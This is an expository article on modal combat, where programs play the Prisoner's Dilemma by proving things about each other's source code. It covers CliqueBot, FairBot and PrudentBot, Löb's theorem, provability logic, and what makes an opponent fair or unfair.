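# Fair and Unfair Opponents in Modal Combat: Agents That Respond to Provable Behaviour and Agents That Respond to Source Code

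## How do programs that prove things about each other play, and what is a fair opponent?

Modal combat is the study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple game about cooperation and betrayal, when the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code. Each program picks its move by searching for mathematical proofs about what the other will do. The name refers to modal logics, which add operators such as "necessarily" to ordinary logic; here the operator means "provably". Six authors developed much of the theory at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in Berkeley, California, in April 2013.

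Access to source code creates a difficulty that ordinary game theory does not have. An opponent may respond to what a program does, or to how it is written, including its comments and programming language. A program that loses points because of its comments does not seem to have played badly. Much of the discussion of "fair" and "unfair" opponents is about this difference, though "fair" has several meanings in the literature.

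### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose, at the same moment, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Row's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row earns more by defecting whatever Column does, getting 5 instead of 3 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column. Two players who both reason this way earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0, the "sucker's payoff".

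*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the case for cooperating in a single round to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. Two rational players in the same situation will make the same choice, so either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The argument is controversial because similarity between two players is a weak basis for predicting what the other will do.

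In the 1980s the game theorist Ken Binmore suggested that players modelled as abstract computers might exchange their code before play, though he still thought cooperation irrational. Vladimir Slepnev's draft *loebian cooperation version 2* defines the resulting program game. One player writes a program A, and the other writes a program B. Each program takes the other's source code as input and returns C or D. The two outputs, A(B) and B(A), are the moves in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. The players' strategic choice is which program to submit.

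### Cooperation between exact copies

The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D. A third program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) arrived at it independently, and Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 under the heading "program equilibrium". Barasz and colleagues later named the program CliqueBot.

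CliqueBot has to compare the opponent's source code with its own, but a program cannot simply contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Programmers solve this with a technique called quining. The program stores the text of all its instructions, leaving out the stored text itself. To rebuild its complete source code, it writes the stored text out once as instructions and once more, in quotation marks, as data. It can then use the result like any other string. Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that this works for any computable task, and the diagonal lemma is the corresponding result for formulas of arithmetic.

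When both authors submit CliqueBot, each earns 3. An author who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium with mutual cooperation in a single-round game. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

The drawback is that even an added comment breaks the arrangement, as *Modal combat*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues), a shorter workshop version of the 2014 paper, gives a historical example. Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other even though they used the same idea. An author could give the program a list of acceptable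 partners, but then every pair of authors would have to anticipate one another before the game.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

A more flexible program might run its opponent to see what it does. When two such programs play each other, neither finishes, because the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. Programs can avoid this loop by using proofs, since it is often possible to prove what a program will return without running it.

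Proofs in modal combat use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA can express facts about programs because a fixed numbering scheme assigns a number, called a Gödel number, to every text, including programs and proofs. "There is a proof of φ" therefore becomes a statement about numbers. Logicians write □φ, pronounced "box φ", for the statement that PA proves φ. Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) is the logic of this symbol. *A primer on provability logic* describes it as propositional logic plus this one operator.

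The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Gödel showed that PA, if consistent, cannot prove ¬□⊥. Adding ¬□⊥ to PA as an axiom gives a stronger theory called PA+1. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so the same step can be repeated. PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom that PA+n is consistent.

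The difference between these theories matters even for trivial programs. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates, since an inconsistent PA would prove every statement. PA+1 includes the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that no such proof exists.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is that if PA proves □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ is true"), then PA proves φ. This is surprising because most people who trust PA would accept the conditional for every φ, yet PA proves the conditional only when it also proves φ.

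An early puzzle of Slepnev's, in *AI cooperation in practice*, illustrates Löb's theorem. A program has access to its own source code and checks every proof up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 otherwise. The program returns 1, although both outcomes look consistent. If a proof that it returns 1 exists within the length limit, the program will find it and return 1, and this can be proved in PA from the program's code. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof therefore exists.

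The standard proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence, a close relative of the quine. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. If PA proved ψ, it would also prove □ψ, and from the two it would derive φ. PA can formalise this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ. The theorem assumes that PA proves □φ → φ, so PA also proves □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ, hence also □ψ, and hence φ.

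Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the 2014 paper, explained why the theorem matters for programs in an introduction that appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015). He said it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe it reasons about. The same self-reference arises when two programs read each other.

### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. A program that searched through all proofs would never halt when no such proof exists. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the players as formulas of arithmetic, where a player's move depends on whether its formula is true. Limiting the length of the proofs makes the players programs that halt, but reasoning about them then requires more care.

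If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, FairBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates too. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev was the first to show. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if the other provably does, and mutual defection seems as stable as mutual cooperation. The proof is clearest for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

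1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. A proof that either program cooperates is sufficient for the other to cooperate.
2. Together these give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each half, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Lines 2 and 3 combine into □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. Line 4 has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" in the place of φ. So PA proves A ∧ B.

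Since PA proves both statements, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The outcome depends on which move requires a proof. Barasz and colleagues remark that FairBot's "positive criterion for action" breaks the tie between the two outcomes. If each program instead defects when it finds a proof that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise, the same five lines prove that both defect.

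The argument assumes nothing about the two programs except the implications in line 1, so a FairBot written in BASIC cooperates with one written in the notation of recursion theory, whereas the two CliqueBots failed to cooperate. The programs can also use different axioms. Barasz and colleagues mention a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 and another that uses PA with the added axiom that PA is *in*consistent. These two theories contradict each other, but the programs still cooperate because the reasoning they share is enough for Löb's theorem.

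The definitions determine the results of all the other matches. Each number below is the payoff to the program at the left of its row. CliqueBot gets its 3 only when the opponent is an exact copy of it.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

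FairBot's weakness appears in the first column, where it scores 3 against CooperateBot but could have scored 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault and fix it with a more elaborate program called PrudentBot. They argue that people sympathize with CooperateBot because they imagine a trusting person in its place, but that many things fitting its description, such as a cold virus, call for no such consideration.

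### Behaviour and source code

CliqueBot and FairBot are both unexploitable and both cooperate with themselves, but they choose their moves based on different kinds of facts about the opponent. A single pair of programs illustrates the difference.

CliqueBot can have a twin with different code that makes the same move against every possible opponent, and PA proves that they do. The twin stores CliqueBot's source code as a fixed piece of data and cooperates if the opponent's code matches that data. Adding a comment to CliqueBot would not produce a twin, because the commented program would look for copies of its own commented text and so would behave differently.

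The difference in text does not affect how FairBot plays against the two programs. If PA proves that they always move alike, then any proof that one cooperates with FairBot can be converted into a proof that the other does. No such proof exists for either, so FairBot defects against both. CliqueBot, however, cooperates with its exact copy, which earns 3, and defects against the twin because the twin's text does not match. The twin cooperates with CliqueBot and earns 0, so it can be exploited even though it behaves identically to CliqueBot, which is unexploitable.

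An opponent is *extensional* if its response depends only on what a program provably does, and *intensional* if its response depends on how the program is written. FairBot is extensional and CliqueBot is intensional. FairBot's move depends on what PA can prove about the opponent, so it defects against a program that cooperates if PA cannot prove that it does. Barasz and colleagues call this kind of agent "behavioral." In their definition, two agents are "behaviorally equivalent" when PA proves, for each opponent, that the two make the same move against it, and an agent is behavioral when PA proves that it treats any two such agents alike. Their main theorem on the subject covers *modal agents*, which are programs whose moves depend only on provable facts about the opponent's moves.

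A definition of extensionality has to concern how a program treats other programs that behave alike, as the 2014 definition of a behavioral agent does. Preserving the program's own behaviour is not enough. While writing up the FairBot result, Slepnev wanted to state that cooperation by proof survives minor changes of wording, but he found it hard to define a minor change. He noted in *loebian cooperation version 2* that if it means any change that preserves a program's behaviour against every opponent, then cooperation by quining seems to survive it too, by definition. An altered copy of CliqueBot does still cooperate with CliqueBot under this definition, but CliqueBot defects against the copy.

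Intensional programs also appear in practice. In AXRP's *49* (2026), a podcast interview with Caspar Oesterheld, the host Daniel Filan recalled a tournament of programs with open source code. Many entrants, he said, cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string announcing cooperation and defected otherwise. Filan doubted that this rule makes sense on reflection, since including the string doesn't commit a program to cooperating, but he thought such shortcuts could be better than nothing when a program has little time to analyse its opponent.

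### What "fair" means

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the 2014 authors, defined fairness for decision problems in general, whether or not they involve an opponent. Arbital's *Fair problem class* says that payoffs in a fair problem class depend on the agents' choices and policies and not directly on their algorithms. A policy is an agent's whole plan of what it would do in different circumstances. In the entry's example, a fair problem pays $10 to any agent that chooses X and nothing to an agent that chooses Y. The unfair version pays the $10 only to an agent that chooses X because X comes before Y in the alphabet. An agent that chooses X because it wants money gets nothing, so the payoff depends on the procedure that produced the choice.

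Any fixed opponent in a program game sets a decision problem of this sort for whoever writes the other program. If the opponent is CliqueBot, the problem is unfair by Yudkowsky's definition, because CliqueBot and its twin have the same policy but receive 3 and 0. If the opponent is DefectBot, the problem is fair, because a program gets 0 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, regardless of anything else about it. It is less clear whether FairBot sets a fair problem. FairBot ignores a program's wording, but its response depends on whether PA can *prove* that the program cooperates, and it is debatable whether provability belongs to a program's policy or to its algorithm. The Arbital entry does not settle this, since the unfairness it describes is a reward for having an algorithm "apart from any output or other abstract behavior", and a provable regularity in a program's moves might count as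 abstract behaviour.

The "fair" in FairBot's name refers to reciprocity, since FairBot cooperates with whoever provably cooperates back. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* uses the word in the same way, calling agents fair if they cooperate exactly when there is a proof that their opponent cooperates. This sense of fairness describes how a player behaves and is unrelated to Yudkowsky's definition, which concerns the situation a player is in.

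A *fair opponent* is extensional, meaning that it treats alike any two programs that behave alike. This definition applies the idea of a fair problem to the program that poses it, and it does not depend on reciprocity. DefectBot reciprocates nothing but is a fair opponent, as is CooperateBot. CliqueBot cooperates only where it receives cooperation, which seems like a narrow kind of reciprocity, but it is an unfair opponent. FairBot reciprocates and is also a fair opponent, as long as "behave alike" means "provably behave alike".

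The term "behavioral" dates from the January 2014 paper and applies to agents. "Extensional" was applied to decision problems later that year, when Benja Fallenstein, who had also co-written the paper, expressed an informal notion of fairness in provability logic. Under this notion, which the LessWrong contributor drnickbone had used, a problem is fair if two agents that take the same actions get the same outcome. LaVictoire later described modal agents as "fair-by-construction", which moved the word "fair" back from decision problems to the players.

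## How does the definition of a modal agent exclude reactions to source code?

A modal agent uses a formula of provability logic to choose its move. The formula can mention the opponent's moves, but it has no symbols for anything else about the opponent, so it cannot make the agent react to a comment in the opponent's code or to the language the code is written in. Barasz and colleagues use this limit to prove that every modal agent ignores how its opponent is written.

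### The formula and its helpers

Barasz and colleagues first define an agent broadly, as any formula of arithmetic with at most one blank, which is filled with the opponent's Gödel number. Putting Y's number into X gives a sentence, [X(Y)], which is true if X cooperates with Y and false if X defects. CliqueBot is an agent in this sense, because "the opponent's number equals mine" is a statement about numbers.

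Modal agents are a much narrower class. An agent X is modal if there is a formula φ of provability logic, and a finite list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, such that PA proves the following for every agent Z:

[X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)])

The left side is X's move against Z. The right side depends on Z's moves against X and against the simpler helper agents. The formula φ can combine these moves using "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and the box. It must be *fully modalized*, meaning that every variable is inside a box, as p is in □p.

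Each modal agent also has a *rank*. Agents of rank 0 have no helpers, and an agent of rank k has only helpers of lower rank. In the formulas below, p means that the opponent cooperates with the agent itself, q means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and ⊤ is a statement that is always true.

| Agent | Formula | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
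| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

CooperateBot and DefectBot are trivially fully modalized because they have no variables. PrudentBot's formula starts with FairBot's condition, that PA proves the opponent cooperates with it, and adds a second. PA must also prove that, if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot, which is equivalent to proving in PA+1 that the opponent does so. This rules out opponents that cooperate with everyone. If the second condition required a proof in PA alone, PrudentBot would fail to cooperate with FairBot.

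PrudentBot needs its helper because no modal agent of rank 0 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. The ranks prevent circular definitions, in which X consults Y and Y consults X. Because ranks are natural numbers, any chain of helpers ends after finitely many steps. Barasz and colleagues compare the ranks to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which sorts mathematical objects into levels to avoid similar circularity.

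One formula is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma because an agent that doesn't cooperate defects. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* extends the definition to games with more moves and players, where an agent needs several formulas to determine its move and has to know which position it is playing.

The definition doesn't restrict the text of X. A FairBot written in BASIC is modal as long as PA proves that it acts according to □p. A program that compares its opponent's text with its own and then ignores the result might also be modal. So we can't conclude that CliqueBot isn't modal just because it inspects source code. That conclusion requires a proof that no formula of the permitted kind describes its moves.

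### Why a match has exactly one result

The boxes prevent matches that have no result or more than one. If a formula could use the opponent's move directly, an agent with the formula p would copy its opponent, and an agent with the formula ¬p would do the opposite. In a match between them, no pair of moves would satisfy both rules, because the first requires the moves to match and the second requires them to differ. In a match between two copiers, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy the rules.

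Adding a box turns the copier into FairBot, whose formula is □p. The contrarian's formula becomes ¬□p, so it cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Two theorems about *fixed points* imply that each match now has exactly one result. A fixed point is a solution to an equation in which a statement appears on both sides, such as p ↔ □p, which describes FairBot playing a copy of itself.

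By the modal fixed point theorem, the equation p ↔ φ(p) has a solution if p appears only inside boxes in φ(p). The solution is a formula ψ that doesn't contain p and that GL proves equivalent to φ(ψ). For p ↔ □p, the solution is ⊤, so FairBot cooperates with its copy. For p ↔ ¬□p, the equation behind Gödel's sentence that asserts its own unprovability, the solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. *A primer on provability logic* notes that a computer program can find the solution from the equation.

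By the uniqueness theorem, if PA proves that two sentences satisfy the same equation of this kind, it also proves them equivalent. The theorem applies to any sentences of arithmetic, not only formulas of provability logic, so it covers [X(Y)], which is a sentence about two particular pieces of source code.

The soundness theorem for GL links the two languages. If GL proves a modal formula, PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. The completeness theorem is the converse. If PA proves every such sentence, GL proves the formula. *A primer on provability logic* recommends the two theorems as a shortcut, since a fact about PA often carries over to GL without a derivation from GL's axioms.

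Fixed points also show that an agent gains nothing from a formula that mentions its own move. Barasz and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.6 of their paper that such an agent is still modal, provided that its own move also appears inside a box. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* gives the example of "Payorian FairBot", which cooperates if PA proves that FairBot's provable cooperation implies the opponent's cooperation. With f for the agent's own move and p for the opponent's, the rule is f ↔ □(□f → p). The solution is □p, so the new agent is the original FairBot with a more complicated description. A follow-up by the same author in July 2026 states this conclusion in its title.

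Theorem 4.7 applies these results to any match between two modal agents X and Y. Let φ_X and φ_Y be their formulas.

1. By definition, PA proves that [X(Y)] is equivalent to φ_X, with Y's moves against X and against X's helpers filled in.
2. PA also proves that [Y(X)] is equivalent to φ_Y, with X's moves against Y and against Y's helpers filled in.
3. The matches against helpers involve agents of lower rank. The proof goes up through the ranks, so a formula without variables is already available for each of these matches.
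4. Substituting line 2 into line 1 gives an equation in which [X(Y)] is the only unknown, and it appears only inside boxes.
5. The modal fixed point theorem gives a formula ψ, without variables, that solves the equation. By uniqueness, PA proves that [X(Y)] is equivalent to ψ.

The formula ψ depends only on the formulas of X, Y and their helpers. Rewriting both programs in another language would not change the result if the formulas stayed the same. A tournament organiser could discard the modal agents' source code and work out every match from their formulas.

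### Working out a match world by world

We can find these results without constructing proofs by using a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with every statement either true or false at each world. The statement □ψ is true at world n if ψ is true at every lower world. No world lies below world 0, so every statement that begins with a box is true there, including □⊥. At world 1 and above, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0.

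Such an arrangement is a *Kripke frame*, named after the logician Saul Kripke. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares it to a data structure that tracks levels of quotation: the real match, then a player imagining its opponent, then the player imagining the opponent imagining the player. Frames can branch, but a single line of worlds is enough for matches between modal agents.

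The worlds also correspond to assumptions about which theories are consistent. At world 0, PA is inconsistent. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on. If PA is sound, all of these theories are consistent, so no numbered world matches reality exactly. Barasz and colleagues evaluate a match on the assumption that PA, PA+1, and so on are all consistent. An agent's actual move is therefore the one it makes at all sufficiently high worlds.

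Each agent's move always settles eventually, meaning it stays the same at all higher worlds. Once ψ is false at one world, □ψ is false at every higher world, so each boxed statement can change at most once, from true to false. If none changes between one world and the next, none changes afterwards. A match whose formulas contain ten boxes in total must therefore settle by world 10.

PrudentBot's match with FairBot depends on how FairBot plays against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, which PA can prove only if it is inconsistent. The statement that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot is therefore equivalent to □⊥, which is true at world 0 and false everywhere else.

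| Statement | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Higher worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| If PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot | true | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true |
| FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true |

The second row is true at world 0 because PA is inconsistent there, which makes the "if" part false. At higher worlds it is true because FairBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot's extra condition is this statement with a box in front, so the condition holds at every world.

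Each program then cooperates if the other provably cooperates. Both cooperate at world 0 because all boxed statements are true there. At world 1, each program's move depends on the other's move at world 0, so both cooperate again. The same reasoning applies at every later world. A formula without variables that is true at every world is provable in GL, and hence in PA, so PA proves that both programs cooperate.

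CooperateBot makes the same move against everyone, and this is what PrudentBot's extra condition detects.

| Statement | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Higher worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | true |
| If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false | false |

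The second row is true only at world 0, where its "if" part is false. With a box in front, it is true at worlds 0 and 1, since world 0 is the only world below world 1, but false from world 2 onward, where the box also covers world 1. PrudentBot therefore cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects at every later world. Its actual move is to defect, which earns it 5 where FairBot earns 3.

Against DefectBot, PrudentBot cooperates only at world 0, so it defects and earns 1. This defection satisfies the extra condition when PrudentBot plays a copy of itself. The remaining equation is p ↔ □p, as for FairBot, so the two copies earn 3 each.

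The match between FairBot and the contrarian has a definite result too. At world 0, FairBot cooperates and the contrarian defects. At world 1, both defect. From world 2 onward, FairBot defects and the contrarian cooperates, so FairBot earns 5 and the contrarian earns 0. FairBot defects because PA cannot prove that the contrarian cooperates, and the contrarian cooperates because PA cannot prove that FairBot does.

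Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, two of the 2014 authors, wrote a program that finds the result of a match between any two reasonably simple modal agents. According to *A primer on provability logic*, the program was efficient enough to check the examples in the 2014 paper. Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases are probably impractical to compute. Matches are easier to decide because the formula for a match has no variables and the calculation stops after a known number of worlds.

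More recent software deals with programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theory of such programs in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean verifies every reported result, although some are conditional on open questions about proof length. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes an automated pipeline in the Lean work that writes the proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

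### Opponents that behave alike

Theorem 4.7 covers only matches between modal agents. But the definition of a modal agent specifies its move against every agent, including CliqueBot and others that read source code. A modal agent could conceivably ignore how other modal agents' source code is worded and still react to the wording in non-modal agents. Barasz and colleagues use behavioural equivalence to rule this out.

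Agents Y and Z are *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every agent W, PA proves [Y(W)] ↔ [Z(W)]. This requires only a separate proof for each W, not a single proof that covers all opponents. An agent X is *behavioural* if PA proves [X(Y)] ↔ [X(Z)] whenever Y and Z are behaviourally equivalent. All modal agents are behavioural (Theorem 4.8).

The proof relies on a lemma about substitution. If PA proves that two sentences a and b are equivalent, then replacing a with b anywhere in a modal formula gives a provably equivalent formula. Outside boxes, this follows from ordinary logic. Inside a box, it works because adding the proof of equivalence to any proof of a gives a proof of b, and vice versa. PA can verify this, so it proves □a ↔ □b. Repeating the step from the innermost box outward covers nested boxes. Having the same truth value is not enough, because PA might prove one true sentence and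 fail to prove another.

Theorem 4.8 then has a short proof. Let X be a modal agent with formula φ and helpers X₁, …, Xₙ, and let Y and Z be behaviourally equivalent.

1. By the definition of a modal agent, PA proves [X(Y)] ↔ φ([Y(X)], [Y(X₁)], …, [Y(Xₙ)]).
2. For the same reason, PA proves [X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(X₁)], …, [Z(Xₙ)]).
3. Since Y and Z are behaviourally equivalent, PA proves [Y(X)] ↔ [Z(X)], and likewise for each helper.
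4. By the substitution lemma, PA proves that the right-hand sides of lines 1 and 2 are equivalent. So PA proves [X(Y)] ↔ [X(Z)].

A modal agent is indifferent to its opponent's source code because its formula can contain variables only for the opponent's moves. If the definition also allowed a variable for "the opponent's code contains a comment", line 3 of the proof would fail, because two agents can behave alike when only one of them contains a comment. The proof never uses the requirement that variables stand inside boxes, which ensures that every match between modal agents has a result.

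The proof establishes slightly more than the theorem states, since it requires Y and Z to agree only against X and its helpers, which form a finite list. FairBot has no helpers, so it treats two opponents alike whenever PA proves that they make the same move against FairBot, however much they differ elsewhere. For PrudentBot, the two opponents must agree against both PrudentBot and DefectBot.

The argument also does not depend on searching for proofs in PA. A FairBot could instead search for proofs in set theory, which is much stronger. Set theory proves everything that PA proves, and PA can verify this, so two opponents with provably equal moves would still get the same response. Such a FairBot is behavioural even though the box in the definition of a modal agent refers only to proofs in PA.

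### Why CliqueBot is not a modal agent

The proof of Corollary 4.9 uses a twin of CliqueBot that has different code but is behaviourally equivalent to it. CliqueBot cooperates with its own exact copy and defects against the twin, and both facts can be proved in PA by comparing the source code. If CliqueBot were behavioural, PA would also prove that the two moves are the same, so PA would be inconsistent. CliqueBot is therefore not behavioural, and by Theorem 4.8 it is not modal.

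The same reasoning excludes the tournament entrants that Daniel Filan described, which cooperated with any program whose code contained a string announcing cooperation. PA proves that a plain CooperateBot and a copy with that string added as a comment both cooperate with everyone. But such an entrant defects against the plain version and cooperates with the copy, so no fully modalized formula describes its moves.

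Levine calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" and says a better cooperator would respond to what its opponent does. The 2014 definition requires this of every agent, and the requirement is easy to enforce. A referee who accepted arbitrary programs could not reliably reject those that react to wording, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for every program whether it responds identically to opponents that behave identically. A referee who accepts only formulas just has to check that every variable is inside a box and that the helpers have lower rank. Theorem 4.8 then guarantees that the agent has this property.

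Modal agents are "fair by construction", as LaVictoire put it, because their formulas cannot express a reaction to the wording of an opponent's source code. This guarantee covers only the modal agent's own responses. An opponent that is not a modal agent could cooperate with a FairBot written in BASIC and defect against one written in another language, so the two FairBots would earn different payoffs despite having the same formula.

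## Is responding to provable behaviour the same as responding to actual behaviour?

Modal agents respond to what PA can prove about their opponents' moves, regardless of how the opponents' source code is written. But some true statements about a program's moves have no proof in PA. A modal agent can therefore treat two programs differently even if they make the same move as each other in every match. No agent can respond to the actual moves of every opponent.

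### Why an agent cannot always respond to the actual move

Let Y be the copier from the previous section, which makes the same move its opponent actually makes, and let Z be the program that makes the opposite of its opponent's actual move. When Y plays Z, none of the four possible results fits both rules.

| Y's move | Z's move | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | Z should have defected |
| C | D | Y should have defected |
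| D | C | Y should have cooperated |
| D | D | Z should have cooperated |

The copier, an agent that always makes the same move its opponent makes against it, cannot exist. For any program Y that always returns a move, there is a program Z that runs Y on Z's own source code and returns the opposite move. Z always finishes because Y does, and their moves differ, so Y fails to copy Z. The same is true of agents that are formulas of arithmetic. For every agent Y, the diagonal lemma gives an agent Z for which PA proves [Z(Y)] ↔ ¬[Y(Z)]. The argument closely resembles Alfred Tarski's proof that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth.

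One response, taken by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) in *Program equilibrium*, is to let programs refer to each other's actual moves and accept that some matches have no result. They wanted to replace CliqueBot's comparison of texts with a comparison of behaviour, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. So they used a simpler language in which each strategy is a decision tree, and the condition on a branch can mention what the other players do, even later in the game. An outcome is "coherent" if the conditions in each player's program justify all of that player's decisions. The copier and the reverser have no coherent outcome, while two copiers have two. They identify a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome, but also show that checking whether any exists is NP-complete in general, so large cases are probably impractical. Barasz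 and colleagues object that an approach that often gives several answers or none is not an algorithm for playing the game.

Another response is to let the players randomise. The copier and the reverser are in effect playing matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein and Taylor, 2015) applies this idea to programs that predict each other. These programs can consult an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle.

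*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how such an oracle avoids paradox. A program queries the oracle on whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of the answer. No fixed answer is correct. But the oracle may answer at random when the true probability equals the one in the query, so it can answer yes half the time, and the program then returns 1 half the time. In the same way, the copier and the reverser can each cooperate with probability one half, but their moves are then no longer definite.

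Modal combat keeps moves definite by using FairBot, the copier with a box, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. FairBot's reverser, Z, does the opposite of whatever FairBot does against it. If PA proved that Z cooperates, FairBot would cooperate and Z would defect, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, it has no such proof, so FairBot defects and Z cooperates. The match has a definite result, but FairBot's move doesn't match Z's actual move.

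### What PA cannot prove about FairBot

FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this. As in the match with PrudentBot, the statement that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot is equivalent to □⊥, so PA would have to prove its own consistency to prove that FairBot defects.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains why a consistent theory like PA cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's first theorem uses a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "PA does not prove G". PA also proves that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G. So if PA proved its own consistency, it could prove "PA does not prove G", and therefore G. But by the first theorem, a consistent PA cannot prove G.

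The problem extends to all of FairBot's defections. FairBot defects when its search finds no proof. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, so a proof that even one such search fails would also prove that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, it never proves that FairBot defects against anyone. PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

This is why PrudentBot uses PA+1 when it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. A variant that uses PA for both tests has the formula □p ∧ □¬q, where p again means that the opponent cooperates with the agent and q means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The variant's match with FairBot goes as follows.

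1. Since the opponent is FairBot, q is equivalent to □⊥.
2. The variant's second test, □¬q, is therefore equivalent to □¬□⊥, which says that PA proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. PA can formalise this reasoning, so it proves that □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥.
4. An inconsistent PA would also prove p, so the whole formula □p ∧ □¬q reduces to □⊥.
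5. PA is consistent, so the variant defects.
6. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the variant cooperates, which would mean proving □⊥. A sound PA does not prove this, so FairBot defects too.

The row of worlds from the previous section gives the same result.

| Statement | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Higher worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | false | true | true | true |
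| PA proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| The variant cooperates with FairBot | true | false | false | false |
| FairBot cooperates with the variant | true | true | false | false |

The variant and FairBot earn 1 each, whereas the real PrudentBot and FairBot earn 3 each. FairBot does defect against DefectBot, which is what the variant's second test checks, but the variant cannot find a proof of it. The variant also defects against its own copy, which is the failure that Barasz and colleagues mention. The variant defects against DefectBot because its proof search fails, so its copy cannot prove in PA that it defects.

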